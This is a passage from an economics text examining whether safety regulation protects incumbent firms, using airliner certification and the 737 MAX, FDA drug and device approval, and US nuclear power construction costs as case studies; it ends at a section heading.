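Bombardier of Canada spent about $6 billion developing its C Series, and estimates for Boeing's 787 reach about $30 billion. Manufacturers do not publish a separate figure for certification, and it would be hard to calculate one, because any sensible company would test its wings and engines even without a regulator. Suppose that an airliner costs $10 billion to develop and that $1 billion of this is spent only to satisfy the regulator. In the Cournot model of the previous section, removing that $1 billion would raise n + 1 by about 5 per cent. A market with room for two manufacturers would still support only two.

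Delays in certification can cost a manufacturer more than the testing itself. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020 and was still uncertified at the end of 2025. In October 2025, Boeing moved the first delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. Technical problems and stricter review each caused some of the delay. Boeing, an incumbent, could survive the loss, but a newcomer with only one aircraft to sell might not.

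The history of other manufacturers suggests that certification is not the main reason Boeing and Airbus dominate. Airbus itself entered the market in the 1970s. It obtained FAA approval for its first airliner, and European governments paid much of the development cost.

Embraer of Brazil has also had little trouble with certification. In February 2018 the Brazilian, American and European regulators certified its E190-E2 on the same day. But Embraer's largest jet seats 146 people, and the company has not built a direct rival to the bigger versions of the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. That would require a much larger investment, and Embraer would have to compete with Boeing and Airbus for the same customers.

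Bombardier did challenge Boeing and Airbus, with the C Series. Canada certified the aircraft in December 2015, and the United States and Europe followed six months later. By then the programme was about $2 billion over budget, and Quebec's government had put in $1 billion to rescue it. In 2017 Boeing complained that Bombardier was using subsidies to sell the aircraft to Delta below cost, and the US Commerce Department proposed duties of nearly 300 per cent. Bombardier agreed to give Airbus a majority of the programme for essentially nothing. The duties never took effect, because a US trade commission ruled against Boeing in January 2018. Boeing had tried to use the government against a competitor, but through trade law rather than safety law.

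China's state-owned COMAC is a more mixed case. China's regulator certified its C919 in 2022, so certification no longer holds it back at home. Yet COMAC delivered only about 15 C919s in 2025, against an original target of 75, and it depends on imported engines. Certification is still a barrier abroad. In 2025 the head of Europe's aviation regulator said that approval would take another three to six years. It is hard to tell from outside whether caution or protectionism explains the wait, but the C919's slow start in China shows that a foreign certificate would not be enough on its own.

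Certification does favour incumbents in one respect. A manufacturer can update an old design under an amended certificate, and the parts it leaves unchanged can often meet older standards, while a newcomer's design has to meet all the current ones. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

The lack of a rule can also hold newcomers back. Congress told the FAA to update its standards for electric aircraft engines by May 2027, but AIN (2026) reports that the work stalled after the advisory committee the FAA had planned to use lost all its members in August 2025. Makers of electric aircraft can still ask for special conditions, but they must then negotiate their own rules with the agency. For small conventional aircraft, GAO describes how the FAA replaced detailed design requirements in 2016 with rules about how an aircraft must perform, partly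 to reduce costs. An agency trying to protect incumbents would have little reason to do this. Type certification raises the cost of entry, but the evidence does not show either form of capture.

### Boeing's employees as FAA representatives

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has authorised people in the industry to approve work on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing had a unit for this purpose, staffed by employees it chose and paid, which grew to about 1,500 people. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised the unit. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to the Boeing unit.

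The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the nose and the airflow. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed too. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

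Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a system that would operate in rare, high-speed conditions and move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but Boeing did not update the safety assessment, and key FAA engineers were unaware of it. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem familiar, because it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. One of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

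The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. The investigators had about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. The problems they identified included production pressure, a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Some of these representatives, for example, knew that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic, but they did not tell the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers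 had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who worried that debris from an engine failure could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* (2020) notes that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation had reached a milder conclusion. It considered delegation sound and doubted that reviewing the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

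A regulator can be deceived without being captured, since an official who lacks a crucial fact may still be independent. But under delegation, Boeing employed the people who were supposed to report such facts, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's theory a firm has to win an agency's silence with favours. Managers at the agency overruled their own specialists, which is more direct evidence of capture. Boeing and its trade association also lobbied for wider delegation, which Congress granted in a law of October 2018, too late to affect the MAX's certification.

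Together these facts are good evidence of corrosive capture. The capture was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, and few people would have been safer with no certification at all. Lighter oversight may have helped Boeing respond quickly to Airbus's new A320, but it did not secure Boeing's position for long. Regulators then grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

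### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. Supervisors who interfere with those employees face penalties. Congress later extended parts of the law, and the FAA told a House committee that Congress had also added yearly training for those employees.

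One provision required a modern cockpit alert system on two further versions of the MAX unless Boeing certified them by December 2022. Boeing missed the deadline and lobbied for relief, and Congress lifted the requirement but in exchange made Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. Boeing argued on safety grounds that pilots who switch between versions need the same alerts in each, so this is at most a mild example of an industry weakening a rule.

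Evidence on whether the law has worked is mixed. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for managers to retaliate against employees acting for the FAA. In January 2024 a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. This was a production failure, so it is weak evidence about the review of designs, which was the law's main concern. In July 2025 Elias and Tang (2025), who advise Congress on aviation, still listed the FAA's progress on the required certification changes as a subject Congress might examine.

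After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. Boeing has so far lost sales because of the tighter oversight, and Airbus, its only large competitor, has gained an advantage.

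## Medicines and medical devices: approval before sale

Certification adds relatively little to the cost of a new airliner. Drug companies would do some testing anyway, but the large clinical trials that regulators require make up much of the cost of a new medicine. Approval rules can therefore have a greater effect on which companies compete in medicine than in aviation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines and medical devices can be sold, and it also reviews e-cigarettes.

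### The 1962 amendments

Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to give the FDA evidence that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the FDA could extend to 180 days.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began hearings on the drug industry. Witnesses described companies that made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results and promoted them to doctors with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company accepted that research produces many failures, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures".

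Kefauver's bill would probably have stalled without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Most of the victims were in Europe. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but the company had given it to some American doctors for experimental use, with little supervision. The news alarmed the public, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962.

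Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective for its claimed use as well as safe. The law also removed the deadline, so they had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug. Before testing a drug on people, they had to submit animal results and a trial plan, and the FDA could stop or change a trial at any point. Little in this history suggests that established companies sought the law. Its main sponsor was a senator who had spent years attacking their prices.

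### The fall in new drugs

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs that contain a single compound nobody has marketed before) a year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was only 16.1. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how much of this fall the 1962 drug amendments had caused.

New drug introductions had already started falling, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. His equation accounted for nearly all of the early fall. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

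Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were useless, so Peltzman looked at how expert buyers judged the drugs introduced just before the law. Many large hospitals had expert committees choose their drugs. A year after introduction, the new drugs of 1960–62 had 5.6 per cent of hospital sales in their categories and 14.0 per cent of sales outside hospitals, which suggests that the experts were sceptical. Three years later the hospital share had risen to 11.8 per cent, close to the 13.6 per cent outside. The hospital share would hardly have doubled if experience had shown the drugs to be worthless.

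The American Medical Association's evaluations fit Peltzman's argument less well. Counting every doubtful case against the drugs, he found that 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The amendments may therefore have screened out some bad drugs. But he estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs missing from the market, and avoided at most $150 million in waste. Weaker price competition cost them about another $50 million. He compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

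Peltzman's estimate of waste covers only new compounds. The Association's reviewers were particularly critical of combination drugs, which put several existing compounds in one pill. Other new products fell from 298 a year to 94, and about 80 per cent of them were combinations. Peltzman acknowledged in a footnote that this omission might be important, and it probably led him to underestimate what the amendments saved.

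Peltzman's data also show that companies moved towards larger markets after 1962. The average category that an important new drug entered accounted for 1.8 per cent of all prescriptions before that year and 3.5 per cent afterwards. This may be because the cost of a trial is largely fixed, and so is easier to recover in a larger market.

### The comparison with Britain

The FDA first responded to such findings by saying that the number of truly important new drugs had not fallen. Most outside lists of important drugs did show a fall, and the agency later argued that the decline was real but had a scientific cause, because companies had found antibiotics, tranquillisers and diuretics in the 1950s and the remaining diseases were harder to treat. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies more afraid of damaging their reputations.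 He thought introductions would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's method cannot rule out either explanation, because it attributes to the law everything that his equation fails to predict.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore used Britain as a control in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British families directly. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

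They measured each country's research productivity by dividing the number of new drugs its industry discovered and introduced by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of about three in Britain and six in the United States. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. More careful regressions estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for over a third of the total rise.

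The FDA was thus partly right that discovery was slowing everywhere. The study had British figures for only two years before 1962, and it counted drugs without adjusting for their quality. American doctors may also have reacted more strongly to thalidomide because they feared malpractice suits. Two other biases work in the opposite direction. Britain tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to bear American costs. Later figures support the study's conclusion. After Britain began to require proof of efficacy, its research productivity fell by more than half between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

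A doubling of cost can hurt smaller companies more than larger ones. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends as the control but separated American companies by how much they spent on research. The smaller ones suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest suffered only moderate reductions and apparently benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from reduced competition than they lost in research. The Cournot example showed how this can happen.

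Grabowski and colleagues report that drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 captured about 20 per cent of total drug sales, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 captured 5.5 per cent. Companies with successful older drugs could have benefited from this weaker competition from new ones. Grabowski and colleagues also report an estimate that the industry's pre-tax return on research fell from 22.8 per cent in the early 1960s to 6.6 per cent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972.

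Thomas's result is among the best evidence from any industry that a safety rule can favour large firms, but it is not evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require proof that the companies sought the rule. Peltzman thought the law had done consumers considerable harm, but he found it hard to explain as a disguised cartel.

### An agency that guards its reputation

The FDA's decisions have also favoured large companies. According to a 1995 government audit, companies that submitted more applications got faster reviews, and a study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 found that companies with more employees and more research did too. Stigler would have inferred capture from this. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show that the pattern could arise even if no company had any political influence.

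In Carpenter's model the FDA wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation and is hard to undo. Refusing to decide angers patients who want the drug. Waiting has one advantage, which is that the FDA learns more. If a drug's true rate of harm is μ, the harm that the agency has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where σz(t) is random variation with a variance of σ²t. The FDA can estimate μ by dividing the observed harm by the time. The standard error of that estimate is σ/√t, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as long. Each extra month adds less information than the last, and the FDA approves the drug once the benefit of doing so exceeds both the expected harm to its reputation and the value of waiting.

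A company the FDA already knows gets through this process faster. Suppose the agency wants the equivalent of 16 months of evidence, and a company's earlier drugs supply 4 of those months. The FDA can decide on that company's new drug after 12 months, while an unknown company waits the full 16. In Carpenter's model, a familiar company can have this advantage even if its safety record is worse than average, because the FDA has less left to learn about it. Large companies can also more easily afford to wait.

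The first drugs for a disease also have an advantage. Patients with no treatment press the FDA hard for approval, and the agency loses goodwill if it delays. By the time a fifth drug arrives, most patients have a treatment and the pressure has eased, so the agency can be more cautious, even if the fifth drug is better.

Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, looked for this effect in 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later entrants did wait longer, with a drug one standard deviation later in the order of entry, on a logarithmic scale, taking 3.6 months more. The delays depended heavily on the disease and not on the company. That fits pressure from patients better than capture, because if the first companies had used their influence to hold up rivals, the delays should have depended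 on which companies were involved. The sample leaves out drugs that the FDA refused or that companies abandoned, so it cannot show whether the process kept some newcomers out.

The effect appears to have been stronger after the 1962 amendments, which gave the FDA more freedom to delay. It did not change after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews in exchange for meeting deadlines. *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) reports that many critics of the industry believe these fees have made the FDA too lenient, while investors and patient groups complain that it is still too slow. Carpenter told the magazine that the system's flaws came from how Congress had tried to balance safety and speed, not from a single culprit in industry or government.

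Carpenter developed the reputation theory at length in a history of the FDA. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, admired the history but found it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. The theory suggests a different remedy from the one for capture. If a neutral agency favours familiar companies because it knows little about the others, clearer instructions and more reviewers might help newcomers, but keeping lobbyists away will not.

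### The first device of its kind

Evidence from medical devices supports the case for clearer instructions. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than the company that followed it, the reverse of the pattern in drugs. Stern estimated that the delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing the device to market.

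Stern found that approval times depended mainly on whether companies knew what to put in an application and how to present it, and that the novelty of the technology made little difference. When the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, later applicants were approved faster. Stern also found that companies short of money were less likely to be the first into a new device market. The first company in effect does the work of finding out what the regulator requires, and its competitors then use the answer. If those competitors are large companies that can afford to wait, review favours them even though they enter the market later.

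### Moving devices to lighter rules

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and full approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of Class I devices generally need only to register the factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

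The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, which has less strict rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these moves to measure what the stricter rules had been preventing. He compared each type, before and after its move, with similar types that stayed in the same class. As a check, he also compared it with types that treated related illnesses and types that the FDA moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves.

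After the FDA moved twelve types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, the number of companies submitting their first ever device rose by 600 per cent. The percentage is large because the starting point was low. The increase was from about one new company per device type each decade to about seven. Patents and new products rose to between two and four times their earlier levels. Established companies also entered these markets more often, but submissions rose by about 850 per cent among companies with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50 per cent among those with the most.

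Rogers checked whether 20 new makers of spinal implants were actually subsidiaries of large companies, and found that only one was. Other companies bought just two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

Prices did not fall after these moves, but when devices went from Class II to Class I, the price of outpatient procedures using them fell by 32 per cent. Rogers got that figure by using a language model to match devices to procedures. When he used matches made by human coders instead, the fall was less than half as large.

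Moving devices from Class III to Class II had no statistically significant effect on safety, though Rogers's preferred estimate shows a worrying rise in hospitalisations. After moves from Class II to Class I, reports of serious harm fell. He thinks this is because manufacturers lost the protection from some lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them, and so had more reason to make their products safe. The improvement was greater among large companies, which have assets a court can seize, than among small ones, which can go bankrupt.

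The results apply to established devices that the FDA had judged suitable for lighter rules. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tends to worsen safety if the technology is less than about 30 years old. For newer and riskier devices, strict testing may do more good than harm. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American device rules with looser European ones and found signs that doctors and patients learned something valuable from the additional American testing. Their model weighs that knowledge against delays and the loss of devices that never reach the market. They could not distinguish American policy from the best possible policy under the model.

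### How the law let in copies

The 1962 amendments also protected companies from competition after their patents had expired. A competitor that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug generally had to repeat the trials showing that the drug was safe and effective. The repeated trials produced no new knowledge, and few companies could recover the expense by selling a cheap copy.

Congress changed this with the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. The maker of a copy, called a generic drug, now has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in much the same way. The FDA then relies on the original company's trials. Lietzan, a law professor, writes that supporting the original application may cost more than a billion dollars, while the application for a copy may cost no more than a few million.

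Suppose a drug's market has a size S of $400 million. If every seller must spend $100 million on trials, the formula for the number of firms that fit in a market gives n = √(400/100) − 1 = 1, so there is room for one seller. If the cost of trials falls to $4 million, n = √(400/4) − 1 = 9, so there is room for nine.

In return, the original manufacturers can recover part of the patent time they lose to trials and review, and for a new compound they generally get five years before a competitor can apply to copy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* lists longer periods of protection for other products, including seven years for drugs that treat rare diseases and twelve for biological medicines. The Act also rewards the first generic maker to challenge a weak patent, which can win 180 days without competition from other generics.

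Generics accounted for about 20% of American prescriptions in 1984 and now account for about 90%. The Act was one cause of this increase, but states also began to let pharmacists substitute generics, and insurers pushed patients towards them. The Act removed a barrier that approval rules had created, without lowering the standard of proof for new drugs.

The remaining barriers are mostly patents. Darrow and Mai (2022) report that between 1986 and 2014 only 26 drugs reached the market without any patent protection. Companies often add secondary patents, for example on a drug's formulation or manufacture. Gupta (2024) reports that some people think these patents are a necessary reward for expensive research, while others think they only prolong a monopoly. The legal scholars Durvasula and Ouellette found no evidence that growing patent portfolios were associated with better drugs or rising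 research costs.

Small changes to approval rules can still affect competition. A 2017 law renewed the fees that generic drug makers pay the FDA and reduced barriers to their entry. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that more companies entered afterwards and prices fell, though the timing alone does not prove that the law caused all of this. Mulligan also calculated that easier copying discourages some innovation, but that consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose from the reduced innovation.

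### Small companies that discover, large ones that test

Many small companies still do drug research, despite the effect Thomas found, but they specialise in the early stages. A small biotechnology company finds a promising compound, patents it and tests it on a small number of people. It then licenses the compound to a large company, or sells itself to one, and the large company pays for the big trials and deals with the FDA. For example, sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, came from a small company called Pharmasset. Gilead, a much larger company, bought Pharmasset for about $11 billion, completed the late trials and won approval in 2013.

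Patents make this trade possible because the small company can reveal its compound without losing the rights to it. Testing in stages also helps, because each set of trial results gives a buyer a better basis for setting a price. A newcomer can therefore profit from an invention without having the money or experience to take it through approval.

This arrangement keeps invention open to small companies but does less to promote competition among sellers. A compound that might have supported a new rival often becomes another product of the established company that buys it. If that company already sells a drug for the same disease, it may have a reason to develop the new one slowly.

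## Nuclear power: strict rules that did not enrich the incumbents

The 1962 drug amendments helped the largest drug companies even though they had not sought the law. American nuclear safety rules also became expensive to meet in the 1970s, but the companies that made reactors lost most of their business. Before that, critics had accused the regulator of being too eager to see reactors built.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

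The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that a single agency could not do all three. AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

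In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident it could operate there safely. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. The commissioners refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

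Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and making the advisers' reports public. It put these reforms in the Price-Anderson Act, which the industry badly wanted because it promised $500 million of government cover for each accident, on top of the $60 million that private insurers would provide. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago without this cover. The reactor makers had few customers and needed to reassure utilities more than to exclude competitors. This differs from Stigler's expectation that industries would prefer limits on entry to subsidies, which newcomers would share.

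Reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent. Most of the new reactors were much larger than any in operation, and engineers were no longer sure that the containment building would hold if a core melted. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971 the AEC tested a small model of such a system, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the results even from its congressional overseers. It had also taken money from safety research to pay for breeder reactors.

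Much of this resembles corrosive capture, but industry was only one source of the pressure. Congress had told the AEC to develop nuclear power, and the committee that oversaw the agency complained about slow progress. The AEC hid the cooling tests partly to protect its own breeder programme. Utilities did not feel that they controlled the agency, and one executive called its licensing process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that the companies caused the leniency, but the AEC's own ambitions explain a good deal of it.

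By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two roles of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), promoting the industry and regulating its safety, according to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That October, President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The new NRC took over safety in January 1975. Another new agency took over research and promotion. It became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

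### How much of the cost came from regulation

Nuclear plants were becoming more expensive before the rules became much stricter. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an AEC report that costs had risen by 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968. Wages and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of the increase.

Then the requirements multiplied. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to take full account of a new environmental law. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to stricter fire protection. In March 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC paused licensing and imposed hundreds of new requirements, many of which also applied to half-built plants.

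*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. It uses the "overnight" cost, which excludes interest on construction loans. For American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished later, the median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and construction took 2.2 times as long. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea.

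The study does not estimate what share of the cost was due to regulation. If the NRC's response to the accident were the only reason the later plants cost more, it would account for about 64 per cent of their cost (1.8 divided by 2.8). Nordhaus argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that the timing of cost increases points to regulation in two cases, because reactors completed after the AEC rewrote its rules in response to Calvert Cliffs also cost about 25 per cent more and took over two years longer to build. He runs the institute, which favours nuclear power, and he accepts that inflation and a lack of standard designs contributed.

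Two groups of researchers published replies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, agreed that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly through regulation, but pointed out that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident. They also objected that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had no independent audit. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noted that the 2016 paper gave the number of South Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97 per cent had gone over budget, and the median overrun was 65 per cent. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs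 with the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost.

Both replies criticised the use of overnight costs, since interest made up an average of 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. This is a fair criticism of the claim that nuclear costs have no inherent tendency to rise, but it does not weaken the case against regulation, because delay increases interest. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion evenly over six years and pays 10 per cent interest. The plant costs just under $7 billion by the time it opens. If new rules stretch the same work over twelve years, it costs more than $9 billion, although the overnight cost is still $5 billion.

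In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to separate the causes of cost overruns. They first checked whether American plants became cheaper when builders repeated a design. For all four standard designs they examined, costs rose as utilities built more plants, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 parts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase in cost came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings. A government database from the time listed the spread of safety rules as a cause, but also work that crews had to redo, managers distracted by inspections, and low morale. These causes are hard to separate, since a new rule may force a crew to redo its work.

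For a more precise estimate, they modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety inspection and compliance interfering with work on site. About another 30 per cent came from research and development, including a redesign that made the steel shell five times as thick. The remaining 40 per cent came from worsening performance on site that no rule had directly required. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or crews got in each other's way.

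The 30 per cent figure probably underestimates the total cost of safety rules, because some of the redesign had a safety purpose and changing rules may have made the site harder to manage. Eash-Gates and colleagues also had to judge which cause to blame for slower work. The containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the share for a whole plant could be quite different. Their result does not contradict the jump that Lovering and colleagues found after Three Mile Island, because productivity on nuclear sites also fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. Regulation was very likely a major cause of the rise in costs, but neither study supports the claim that it was the only one.

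A high cost also does not show that a rule was wrong. The Cato Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, notes that some of the rules responded to events such as the Browns Ferry fire, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost. Nordhaus thinks they were not, because even the accident at Three Mile Island gave people nearby an average dose of about 2 millirem, less than a chest X-ray.

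### Who gained

Four companies sold nearly all American reactors: General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. General Electric and Westinghouse tried to create the market in the 1960s by offering to build complete plants for a fixed price, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. If strict rules protect incumbents, these four companies should have profited once the rules made it harder for others to enter.

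Instead their customers, the utilities, eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years. *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, from WISE International, a group that opposes nuclear power, counts more than 200 orders, half of which never became working plants. The collapse began before the Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a study with data to 1976, already described the industry's history as a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story".

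The Cournot model shows why a safety rule can ruin every seller. In the earlier examples, rules added a fixed cost, which drives some firms out and can leave the others better off. Much of the cost of nuclear safety, such as thicker walls and slower concrete work, recurs with every plant. This reduces a − c, the gap between the most that any customer would pay and the cost of supplying one more plant. S depends on the square of that gap. Suppose S is 25 times the fixed cost F, so that exactly four vendors fit. If new rules cut the gap to a third, S falls to about 2.8 times F. Even a monopolist would then lose money, because it would earn only S/4, or about 0.7 times F, before paying its fixed cost.

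Salop and Scheffman's condition for firms to gain from higher costs, that customers lack good alternatives, was also not met. Utilities could build coal plants instead, so reactor makers could not pass on their higher costs.

The market did become more concentrated. Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors, and Combustion Engineering's nuclear business became part of Westinghouse. But Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 because of cost overruns on reactors it was building in Georgia and South Carolina. The owners abandoned the South Carolina project after spending $9 billion. The two Georgia reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. The surviving firms earned steadier money from fuel, repairs and the upgrades that the NRC required at existing plants. Strict rules helped them in this way, but the work was a poor substitute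 for selling reactors.

Many utilities were hurt financially too. State regulators usually let them charge customers for the full cost of a plant plus a return, but some refused when costs became very large. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 because of its Seabrook plant.

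At first, owners of finished plants gained little from the lack of new ones, because states set electricity prices according to cost. Some owners profited after states introduced competitive markets in the late 1990s. Then cheap gas pushed prices down, and several plants closed early. Existing reactors have become valuable again as electricity demand has grown. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The difficulty of building new reactors presumably raises the value of such deals, but companies would not have lobbied for strict rules in the 1970s to earn a profit 45 years later.

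Coal companies gained sooner than gas companies. Coal's share of American electricity rose from about 44 per cent in 1975 to 57 per cent in 1985. Much of that growth replaced oil, and nuclear power's share also rose as utilities finished reactors they had ordered earlier. The pressure for strict nuclear rules came mainly from environmental groups, the courts and the accident, so the benefit to competing fuels is weak evidence that their producers captured the NRC.

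### Faster licensing since 2024

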